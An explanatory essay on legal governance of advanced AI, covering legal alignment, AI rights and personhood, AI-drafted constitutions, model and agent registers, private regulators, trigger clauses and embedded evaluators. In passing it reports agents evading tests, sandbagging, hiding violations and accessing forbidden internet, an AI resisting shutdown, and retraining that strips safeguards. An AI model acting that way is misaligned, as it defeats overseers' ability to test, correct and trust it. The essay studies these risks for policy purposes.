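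Current agents are far from reliably following the law. *Agentic Evaluation of Copyright Law Compliance* (2026) found that they tend to put finishing the task ahead of legal limits. Kolt reports that telling an agent to obey the relevant law sometimes helps. But agents can often recognise a test and behave differently in it, so a good score may not predict how they behave in real work. More capable agents might also hide violations in ways that people could not detect.

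Perfect obedience to the law would not be enough either. The security researcher Bruce Schneier imagines giving an AI all the world's laws and financial data with the goal of "maximum profit legally", and expects it to find loopholes that nobody understands. Billions of agents could also make decisions that are individually lawful but together cause serious harm, much as every insurer could lawfully stop hiring claims handlers. Kolt and colleagues accept this and call legal alignment a "lower bound".

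An agent that follows the law also has to work out what the law is. It has to do conventional legal analysis itself, and it will get stuck where lawyers do. For example, an agent that had to obey American copyright law in July 2025 would have run into the disagreement between Judges Alsup and Chhabria over pirated books. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open how much legal risk such an agent should be allowed to take.

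### The case for giving AI rights

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, think that duties will fail unless AI systems also have something to lose. They consider future systems that match humans in general ability, can plan strategically and have goals that differ somewhat from ours. Under present law, such a system would be property, and its owner would have good reason to switch it off or retrain it. The system would therefore have a reason to resist, which would give people an even stronger reason to act first.

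This is a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which, whatever the other does, each side does better by attacking, although both would prefer mutual peace to mutual attack. The numbers below are invented to illustrate the argument. The first figure in each pair is what humans get and the second what the AI gets.

| | Without trade | With trade |
|---|---|---|
| Both stay peaceful | 3, 3 | 8, 8 |
| Only humans attack | 4, 0 | 4, 0 |
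| Only the AI attacks | 0, 4 | 0, 4 |
| Both attack | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Without trade, each side gets 4 points instead of 3 by attacking a peaceful opponent, and 1 instead of 0 by attacking a hostile one. Threatening the AI with punishment changes little, because it already expects people to shut it down. A right not to be shut down doesn't solve the problem either. It moves some of the benefit of peace from humans to the AI, but there are only 6 points to share and each side needs more than 4 to prefer peace. Humans would also struggle to make a believable promise to respect that right as AI became more powerful.

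Salib and Goldstein would let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for injuries, but not vote. A treaty in which humans and AI systems promised not to destroy each other would be worthless, since nobody would be left to sue after a breach. But a court can enforce a small bargain, such as computing power in exchange for a cancer drug. Because trade creates value, many such bargains would make peace worth more than victory. An AI that owned property could also be fined, so deterrence would work again.

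The table also shows a limit of the argument. Even with trade, a side that expects an attack should still attack. With these numbers, peace is the better choice only if a side thinks the other is more than 20% likely to stay peaceful. That threshold is fairly low, but it rises if trade is worth less or victory is worth more.

People must also have something to sell. Salib and Goldstein argue that an AI could be better at everything and still hire humans. If its time is worth $600 an hour, ten minutes spent inspecting a delivery costs it $100, so it makes sense to pay a person $30 to do it. This assumes that computing power stays scarce. If the AI could spend $1 to run another copy of itself for ten minutes, the person would lose the job.

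Kolt adds that companies have used their legal rights to shape the law in their favour, sometimes at the public's expense, and that AI systems with similar rights could do the same. Salib and Goldstein admit that catastrophic conflict could still happen, but they expect that the incentives to trade will outweigh the added power that rights would give AI systems.

### A company, a person or a thing?

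A legal person is anything the law treats as able to hold rights or duties, whether or not it can act on them. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026) gives the example of children, who have rights but generally cannot make contracts.

Alexander and colleagues distinguish companies, which are fictional persons that the law creates and can abolish, from human beings, who are natural persons with rights the law recognises because of what humans are. They call this recognition "legal identity", and it normally brings a right to life and freedom from slavery. Salib and Goldstein propose giving AI systems roughly the rights of a company. Alexander and colleagues argue that legal identity may suit some future systems better, because treating a humanlike companion robot as an object would force courts into contradictions once people tried to marry it or leave it money.

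People who disagree about whether AI personhood requires consciousness often have different kinds of personhood in mind. *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (2026) points out that companies and states have legal standing without feeling anything, which answers the objection that fictional personhood requires consciousness. In *The Rights Monster*, Hoel and Aguirre (2026) hold that human-like rights require consciousness, which they think current AI is unlikely to have. They also object that frontier systems work in swarms. In the Hugging Face attack, about 1,200 agents exchanged messages, and it is hard to say whether a court should have counted each agent, each model or the whole group as a person.

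Natural personhood would raise a safety problem if switching off a dangerous system counted as killing it. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) argues that courts could give an AI due process and balance its rights against public safety. It adds that systems nobody can align would probably not qualify for personhood.

Many lawmakers want to deny AI legal personhood. An Oklahoma bill of January 2026 would do so, and its sponsor, Cody Maynard, said that AI should have no more rights than a hammer (Public Radio Tulsa, *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status*, 2026). Idaho, Utah and other states have passed or considered similar laws. A Kentucky proposal would also stop people from using AI to escape criminal liability (James, *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'*, 2026).

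Their practical worry is that companies will blame the machine. *Beyond Tools and Persons* (2026) explains that legal scholars call this "responsibility laundering". A company could do it by putting an AI "person" with no money between itself and its victims. Solving this problem doesn't require a ban on personhood, because California's rule against blaming an AI's autonomy addresses it without deciding whether an AI can be a person. Neither the ban nor the rule deals with an agent that has no owner left to sue. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes cutting such an agent off from regulated systems, but leaves open whether the law should ever recognise it as a person.

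### Law written by the systems it governs

Ricaud and Galushko (2026), in *Can AI agents make law?*, tested how well AI writes legal rules. In each session, one language model played six or seven characters, including an idealist, a pragmatist and a libertarian, who drafted a constitution for a nation of AI agents in a virtual world. The characters proposed articles, responded to each other's proposals and made final arguments. A secretary then wrote the text and the others voted on it. Six model families produced 40 constitutions with 627 clauses in total, which Ricaud and Galushko compared with 187 national constitutions and several human-rights and digital-rights texts.

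Most of the clauses recombined human legal ideas. For example, the privacy of the home became a private memory space that only the agent could unlock. Human lawmakers also borrow heavily, but the models rarely addressed the points where a borrowed idea no longer fitted. Some clauses required an agent's consent before it was restored to an earlier version, but none specified whether that consent would bind the restored version. Of 86 clauses about terminating an agent, only 18 specified who could do it. The models mostly treated agents rewriting their own code as a form of learning, and 41 of the 49 clauses on the subject made it a right.

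These results are weak evidence about the best AI systems. The experiment used small or older models, such as Gemini 2.5 Flash, and required the secretary to compress everything into two to four articles, which left little room for procedure. The role-play also sometimes failed. Half the sessions included an authoritarian character meant to oppose the others, but in two model families it voted for everything.

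The experiment does help show a weakness in legal alignment. Suppose a legislature uses a model to draft a statute on AI agents, and the draft gives agents a broad right to modify themselves. A developer trains its next model to follow the statute. That model then helps draft amendments to it, and perhaps helps a judge interpret them. Everyone has obeyed the law, but the law is no longer an independent check on AI, a situation Kolt calls "dizzyingly circular".

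Only parts of the circle exist today. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, a company document and not a law, credits several Claude models with helping to write it. Companies have also long influenced the laws that bind them. But a legislator can ask who paid for a lobbyist's draft and discount it accordingly, while a slant in a model's draft is harder to see. Kolt also warns that the legislature and the courts may rely on the same few models, so one model's bias could affect both a statute and its interpretation. If the law became too complex for people to understand, they could lose the ability to correct it.

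Ricaud and Galushko found that each model family emphasised different subjects, and suggested combining several so that one covers what another misses. People would still have to decide what to ask the models for. The instructions did not tell the models to protect humans, and only 13 of the 40 constitutions mentioned humans.

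## What tools have been proposed to replace or supplement conventional analysis?

In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (2026), Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University argues that lawmakers have concentrated on what AI rules should require and neglected legal infrastructure, the institutions and procedures that produce, update and apply those rules. She proposes registers of frontier models and of AI agents, because an agency cannot regulate a model it does not know about and a court cannot hear a claim against a defendant nobody can identify. She also proposes a market of licensed private regulators.

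### A register of models

American governments register companies, cars, pesticides and doctors, but not AI models. In 2023 Hadfield, former California Supreme Court justice Tino Cuéllar and technology publisher Tim O'Reilly proposed a national register for them. Anyone who wanted to deploy a model beyond the level of GPT-4, then the largest available, would have to tell a government office how much computing and data had gone into it, where the data came from, what tests the developer had run and what risks it knew of. The office would keep this information confidential and could punish false or incomplete entries, but it would not require models to pass any test.

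Business customers would do much of the enforcement. A company would have to check that the model it uses is registered, just as an employer must check that a new worker has permission to work. The check might run automatically each time the company's software calls the model. If the office suspended a registration, customers would have to stop using the model. Hadfield calls this an "off-switch". In June 2026 the Commerce Department improvised an off-switch for Fable 5 using an export law. A statute creating a register could give officials that power explicitly and require them to give reasons and allow an appeal.

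Dickinson's objection that legislators know too little is weaker against a register, because a few companies hold most of the knowledge about frontier models and an office can ask them for it. A register also doesn't prescribe a design, so it creates little lock-in. Regulatory capture is a bigger worry, because if entries are confidential, outsiders could not tell whether officials had ignored a warning.

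The off-switch also has a large gap. The internal research model that did most of the damage to Hugging Face had no customers to check a register, and a suspension would not stop an open-weight model that somebody had already downloaded. Hadfield leaves open whether businesses that run such models internally should have to check the register.

### A register of agents

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, suggested testing an AI agent by giving it $100,000 and telling it to make $1 million on a retail website within a few months. Such an agent might order goods, rent a warehouse and hire people. If it failed to pay a supplier, the supplier might have only an email address and not know whom to sue.

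Registration solves the same difficulty for companies. Each company names someone who will accept legal papers, so a claimant does not have to track down the shareholders. Hadfield would require agents to register too, and require the businesses that deal with them to check that they are registered. Legislators would still have to choose whether the user, the developer or the agent pays, and *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) points out that this choice will affect developers' incentives. An agent that could be sued in its own name would need assets or insurance.

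*Law at the Speed of AI* proposes extending existing digital identity laws to AI agents. It would bar the companies that build agents from running the register, because they would have a conflict of interest.

This proposal requires the least new law, because ordinary contract law can handle the supplier's claim once there is a defendant to sue. It would help much less with agents that break into systems. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were not trying to do business with the company, so it would have had no occasion to check their registration.

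### Regulators that compete for customers

Hadfield's most ambitious proposal, developed with Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark, is a market in regulation. It would work like this:

1. The government sets an outcome. For example, a model must not make it easier for a terrorist group to build a biological weapon than it already is with other tools.
2. It licenses several private regulators, which can be businesses or non-profits. They work out which tests and safeguards would achieve the outcome.
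3. Every developer must hire one of them and follow its requirements.
4. The government supervises the private regulators and can take away their licences.

Hadfield's scheme is meant to fix two problems. Agencies lack the expertise to write technical rules for AI, whereas private regulators could raise money and hire researchers to invent better tests. Companies also largely decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable, as under California's SB 53, and the scheme would give that decision to the government.

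A private regulator has a reason to be lenient, since developers choose which one to pay. Hadfield replies that a regulator that lost its licence would lose its whole business, and that capture is probably no more likely than with a public agency. Credit rating agencies, which are paid by the companies whose bonds they rate, are a discouraging precedent. The economists Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn found in 2011 that the two larger agencies' ratings became more generous and less informative as a third agency, Fitch, gained customers.

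The threat to withdraw a licence works best when the government can observe the outcome. It can count driverless car crashes, but catastrophes are much harder to use as a measure because they are rare. Suppose a private regulator must keep each customer's risk of causing a catastrophe below 1 in 1,000 a year, but a lax regulator tolerates 1 in 100. If the lax regulator has five customers, there is still about a 60% chance that none of them causes a catastrophe in ten years, compared with about 95% if it just met the standard. Since both kinds of regulator will probably have a clean record, the government would have to judge their methods instead, which requires much of the expertise it was short of.

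Hadfield and Clark admitted in *Regulatory Markets* (2023) that such a wholesale change might be infeasible, particularly in the current geopolitical climate.

### Regulating the technology itself

Arbel, Tokson and Lin (2024), in *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, are more concerned with the breadth of AI's effects. They want legislators to regulate AI as a technology, and not only its uses in areas such as hiring and medicine. They would combine oversight before harm occurs with lawsuits and international agreements.

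The article's summary begins with an experiment at MIT. A model that Meta had trained for an estimated $5 million refused to help someone acquire the 1918 influenza virus. Researchers then spent about $200 retraining it to remove the safeguards, and it complied. A law about the use of AI in laboratories would do little about someone who asks for the same help at home, but a law about the technology could address whether Meta should publish the model at all.

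Systemic regulation is more a programme than a single mechanism, so its value depends on who would run it and with what powers. Dickinson's objections also apply to it more than to the other proposals. Arbel calls for precaution, which means restricting a technology when officials know least about it. The industry would also gain more from capturing a regulator responsible for all of AI than from capturing any existing agency.

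Legislators would also have to decide what to regulate. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence (2025)* argues that the individual model is a poor unit of regulation even if the threshold adjusts over time, and considers regulating frontier companies instead, including their internal models and security practices. Such a law would have covered OpenAI's July tests whether or not the company had released a model.

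A more cautious response to ignorance is to prepare in ways that keep a government's options open. Bullock (2026), of the Institute for Law & AI, recommends, for example, encouraging better security at AI labs and building up organisations that can evaluate models. These measures would be useful whether AI turned out to be more or less dangerous than expected.

### Laws that expire or wait

A sunset clause ends a law on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it, which directly addresses lock-in. If the 1996 amendment that extended the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act had expired after ten years, Congress would have had to reconsider it in 2006, fifteen years before the Supreme Court narrowed the Act.

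Legislators do not always reconsider expiring laws carefully. In 2001 Congress put an end date on sixteen surveillance powers in the Patriot Act, and in 2006 it made fourteen of them permanent. The 1994 ban on assault weapons lapsed after ten years because Congress did not renew it. A deadlocked legislature could let an AI safety law lapse just as models became more dangerous, and every renewal gives lobbyists another chance to influence the law.

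A trigger clause in a law already in force creates a duty that begins only when a measurement reaches a set level. A compute threshold is one such trigger. Triggers based on what a model can do track the danger more directly, and AI companies have used them in their own safety policies.

Anthropic's experience shows how a voluntary trigger can weaken. In 2023 the company divided models into safety levels and promised to define the fourth level by the time a model reached the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reports that when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with third-level protections in May 2025, its policy had general capability thresholds for the fourth level but lacked the detailed warning tests it had promised. Anthropic replied that a 2024 revision had replaced the old policy. The company may have had good technical reasons for the revision,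 but a developer that writes its own trigger can change it just before it applies, which a statute would prevent.

### Examiners inside the companies

Registers, private regulators and triggers all depend on someone who can see what happens inside an AI company. In autumn 2026, some outsiders gained that access without a new law. Dario Amodei promised in September to place independent evaluators inside Anthropic, and Sam Altman promised them "employee-like access" at OpenAI.

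Later that month six companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They agreed to have internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside evaluator and a supervisory board committee. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that the accord is not legally enforceable, although President Trump called it "morally binding". The accord does not appoint a common auditor or specify how to test a model, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

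Anthropic announced on October 15, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that staff from METR had started work. OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations a month later. The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with those of Apollo Research and Transluce, two of the assessors at OpenAI.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size or length | Six people | Six people for four months | Six weeks |
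| Access | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors have, except customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | Selected models and OpenAI's alignment tests |
| Conversations | Staff can share information as they would with a colleague | Staff OpenAI has approved; OpenAI must be told before substantive talks with others | Researchers OpenAI has approved |
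| Publication | No veto, but Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR may criticise | Two reports; OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information | No public results about internal-only models |

OpenAI's other two arrangements are also limited. METR will study misbehaviour in one large training run, a narrower task than it had proposed. Goodfire will analyse the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

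According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo can publish what an OpenAI employee says only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but Apollo may disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something. The post objects that none of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) adds that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI told NPR that no standards for this kind of assessment exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors.

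These limits could matter. Weeks before the Hugging Face attack, one team noticed forbidden internet access. An assessor who could read internal messages might have alerted OpenAI's leaders to it, but one who could speak freely only to approved staff would have needed luck to find out.

METR has better access at Anthropic, but the company still decides who gets access. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that both companies had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish. METR takes no money from AI companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. Anthropic does pay another evaluator, the consultancy Accenture, and has said that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*).

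Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, though it admits the comparison is imperfect (Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*). American bank examiners have a legal right to see a bank's records, and their agency can order the bank to stop an unsafe practice. Their reports are generally secret. METR, by contrast, can publish but cannot order anything. If Anthropic ended the arrangement, METR might have a claim for breach of contract, but the public would not.

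### Drafting a trigger

Suppose a legislature wants something firmer. It is worried about biological weapons and passes this rule:

> Before releasing a model, a developer must give it the Virology Capabilities Test. If the model scores above 22.1%, the developer must notify the regulator and may not release the model until its safeguards stop untrained people from getting help with dangerous viruses.

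The test exists, and Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* describes it as a set of questions about troubleshooting complex laboratory work, written so that people cannot find them on the internet. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities. The rule looks certain and measures something closer to the danger than computing power does.

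The trigger would have gone out of date quickly. OpenAI's o3 model scored about 44% in April 2025, so by now the trigger would catch practically every leading model and could not show which were most dangerous. The test could also miss dangers. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) explains that many earlier evaluations treated models like chatbots by asking a question and grading the answer. If an agent can search databases and work on a problem for days, its score may greatly understate how dangerous it is.

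The legislature could let the regulator replace the test, but a developer might then start training a model under one test and finish under another. Letting the developer keep the old test would restore certainty, but the regulator would then be judging the newest models by a test it had already replaced.

The rule does not specify how many attempts the model gets at each question. A model with a 20% chance of answering each question correctly will score about 20% with one attempt, which is under the limit. If it gets five independent attempts and one correct answer is enough, it will score about 67%. A developer could choose the single attempt without lying. The developer could also train the model to do badly on virology questions, or the model might recognise the test and underperform on purpose.

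Outsiders can check a developer's work only if they have the right evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined part of a risk report by Anthropic. The reviewers saw five passages that were missing from the public version, a draft internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. A regulator with no right to such material would have to trust the developer or repeat the test.

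The developer reports 20% and releases the model. The regulator's expert allows five attempts and gets 67%, so the regulator orders the developer to withdraw it. The dispute finally goes to court, where the judge must use conventional legal analysis to decide what "scores" means. In ordinary speech, a score comes from taking a test once. The rule's purpose supports the higher figure, because a terrorist can ask five times. Context helps decide whether the model should have internet access during the test. It probably should, because the experts behind the 22.1% figure did. After Loper Bright, an American judge would not have to accept the regulator's reading unless Congress had left the choice to the regulator.

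How long the case takes may matter more than who wins. If the judge suspends the order during the case and the developer publishes the weights, a later victory for the regulator achieves very little. If the order instead stays in force for two years, the developer can win the case but be left with a model nobody wants.

A second draft could deal with most of this:

> The regulator must publish its testing method and review it every six months. An independent examiner, paid from a levy on all developers, runs the test. If the result exceeds the level set in this law, the developer may not release the model until the regulator approves its safeguards. A court must decide any appeal within sixty days, and the ban stays in force until then. This law expires after five years.

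Under the levy, developers no longer pay their examiners directly. Sixty days for an appeal is demanding but possible, since the Supreme Court decided the Pentagon Papers case in 15. Elected legislators still choose the level of risk, though the regulator can change its practical effect by changing the testing method. Developers can no longer know two years ahead which test their model will face. Dickinson would probably add that large companies can absorb the levy and the delay more easily than small ones, and will volunteer to help write the testing method.

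### Back to statutes and courts

Even the second draft depends on the word "release". A model that escapes during its virology test has not been released in the ordinary sense, so the legislature would face the same problem the EU has with "placing on the market".

Opponents could also challenge the whole law. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance (2025)* supports government approval before release, because responding after a misaligned model is released may be too late, but says policymakers have to work through the constitutional challenges first. Mark gives lawmakers similar advice in *Governing AI R&D*. If courts decide that model weights are speech, for example, a ban on publishing them would be much harder to defend than a duty to register them.

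Private regulators face an additional constitutional risk. Hadfield cites FINRA, a private body that regulates American stockbrokers under government supervision, as a partial model for them. In 2024 the D.C. Circuit stopped FINRA from expelling a firm before the Securities and Exchange Commission had reviewed the decision, because the Constitution probably bars a private body from holding that power alone. A private AI regulator that could shut a developer out of the market would need similar supervision and would lose some of the speed that makes the idea attractive.

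Old laws can sometimes impose binding obligations where voluntary arrangements cannot. A nonprofit still partly controls OpenAI, and state attorneys general supervise charities. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, points out that when OpenAI restructured, the attorneys general secured commitments covering the kind of safety decisions that preceded the Hugging Face attack, such as how to test an unreleased model and how soon to resume after a problem. The attorneys general could do this because OpenAI's founders chose to set it up as a charity in 2015. They have no such power over a company that began as an ordinary business.
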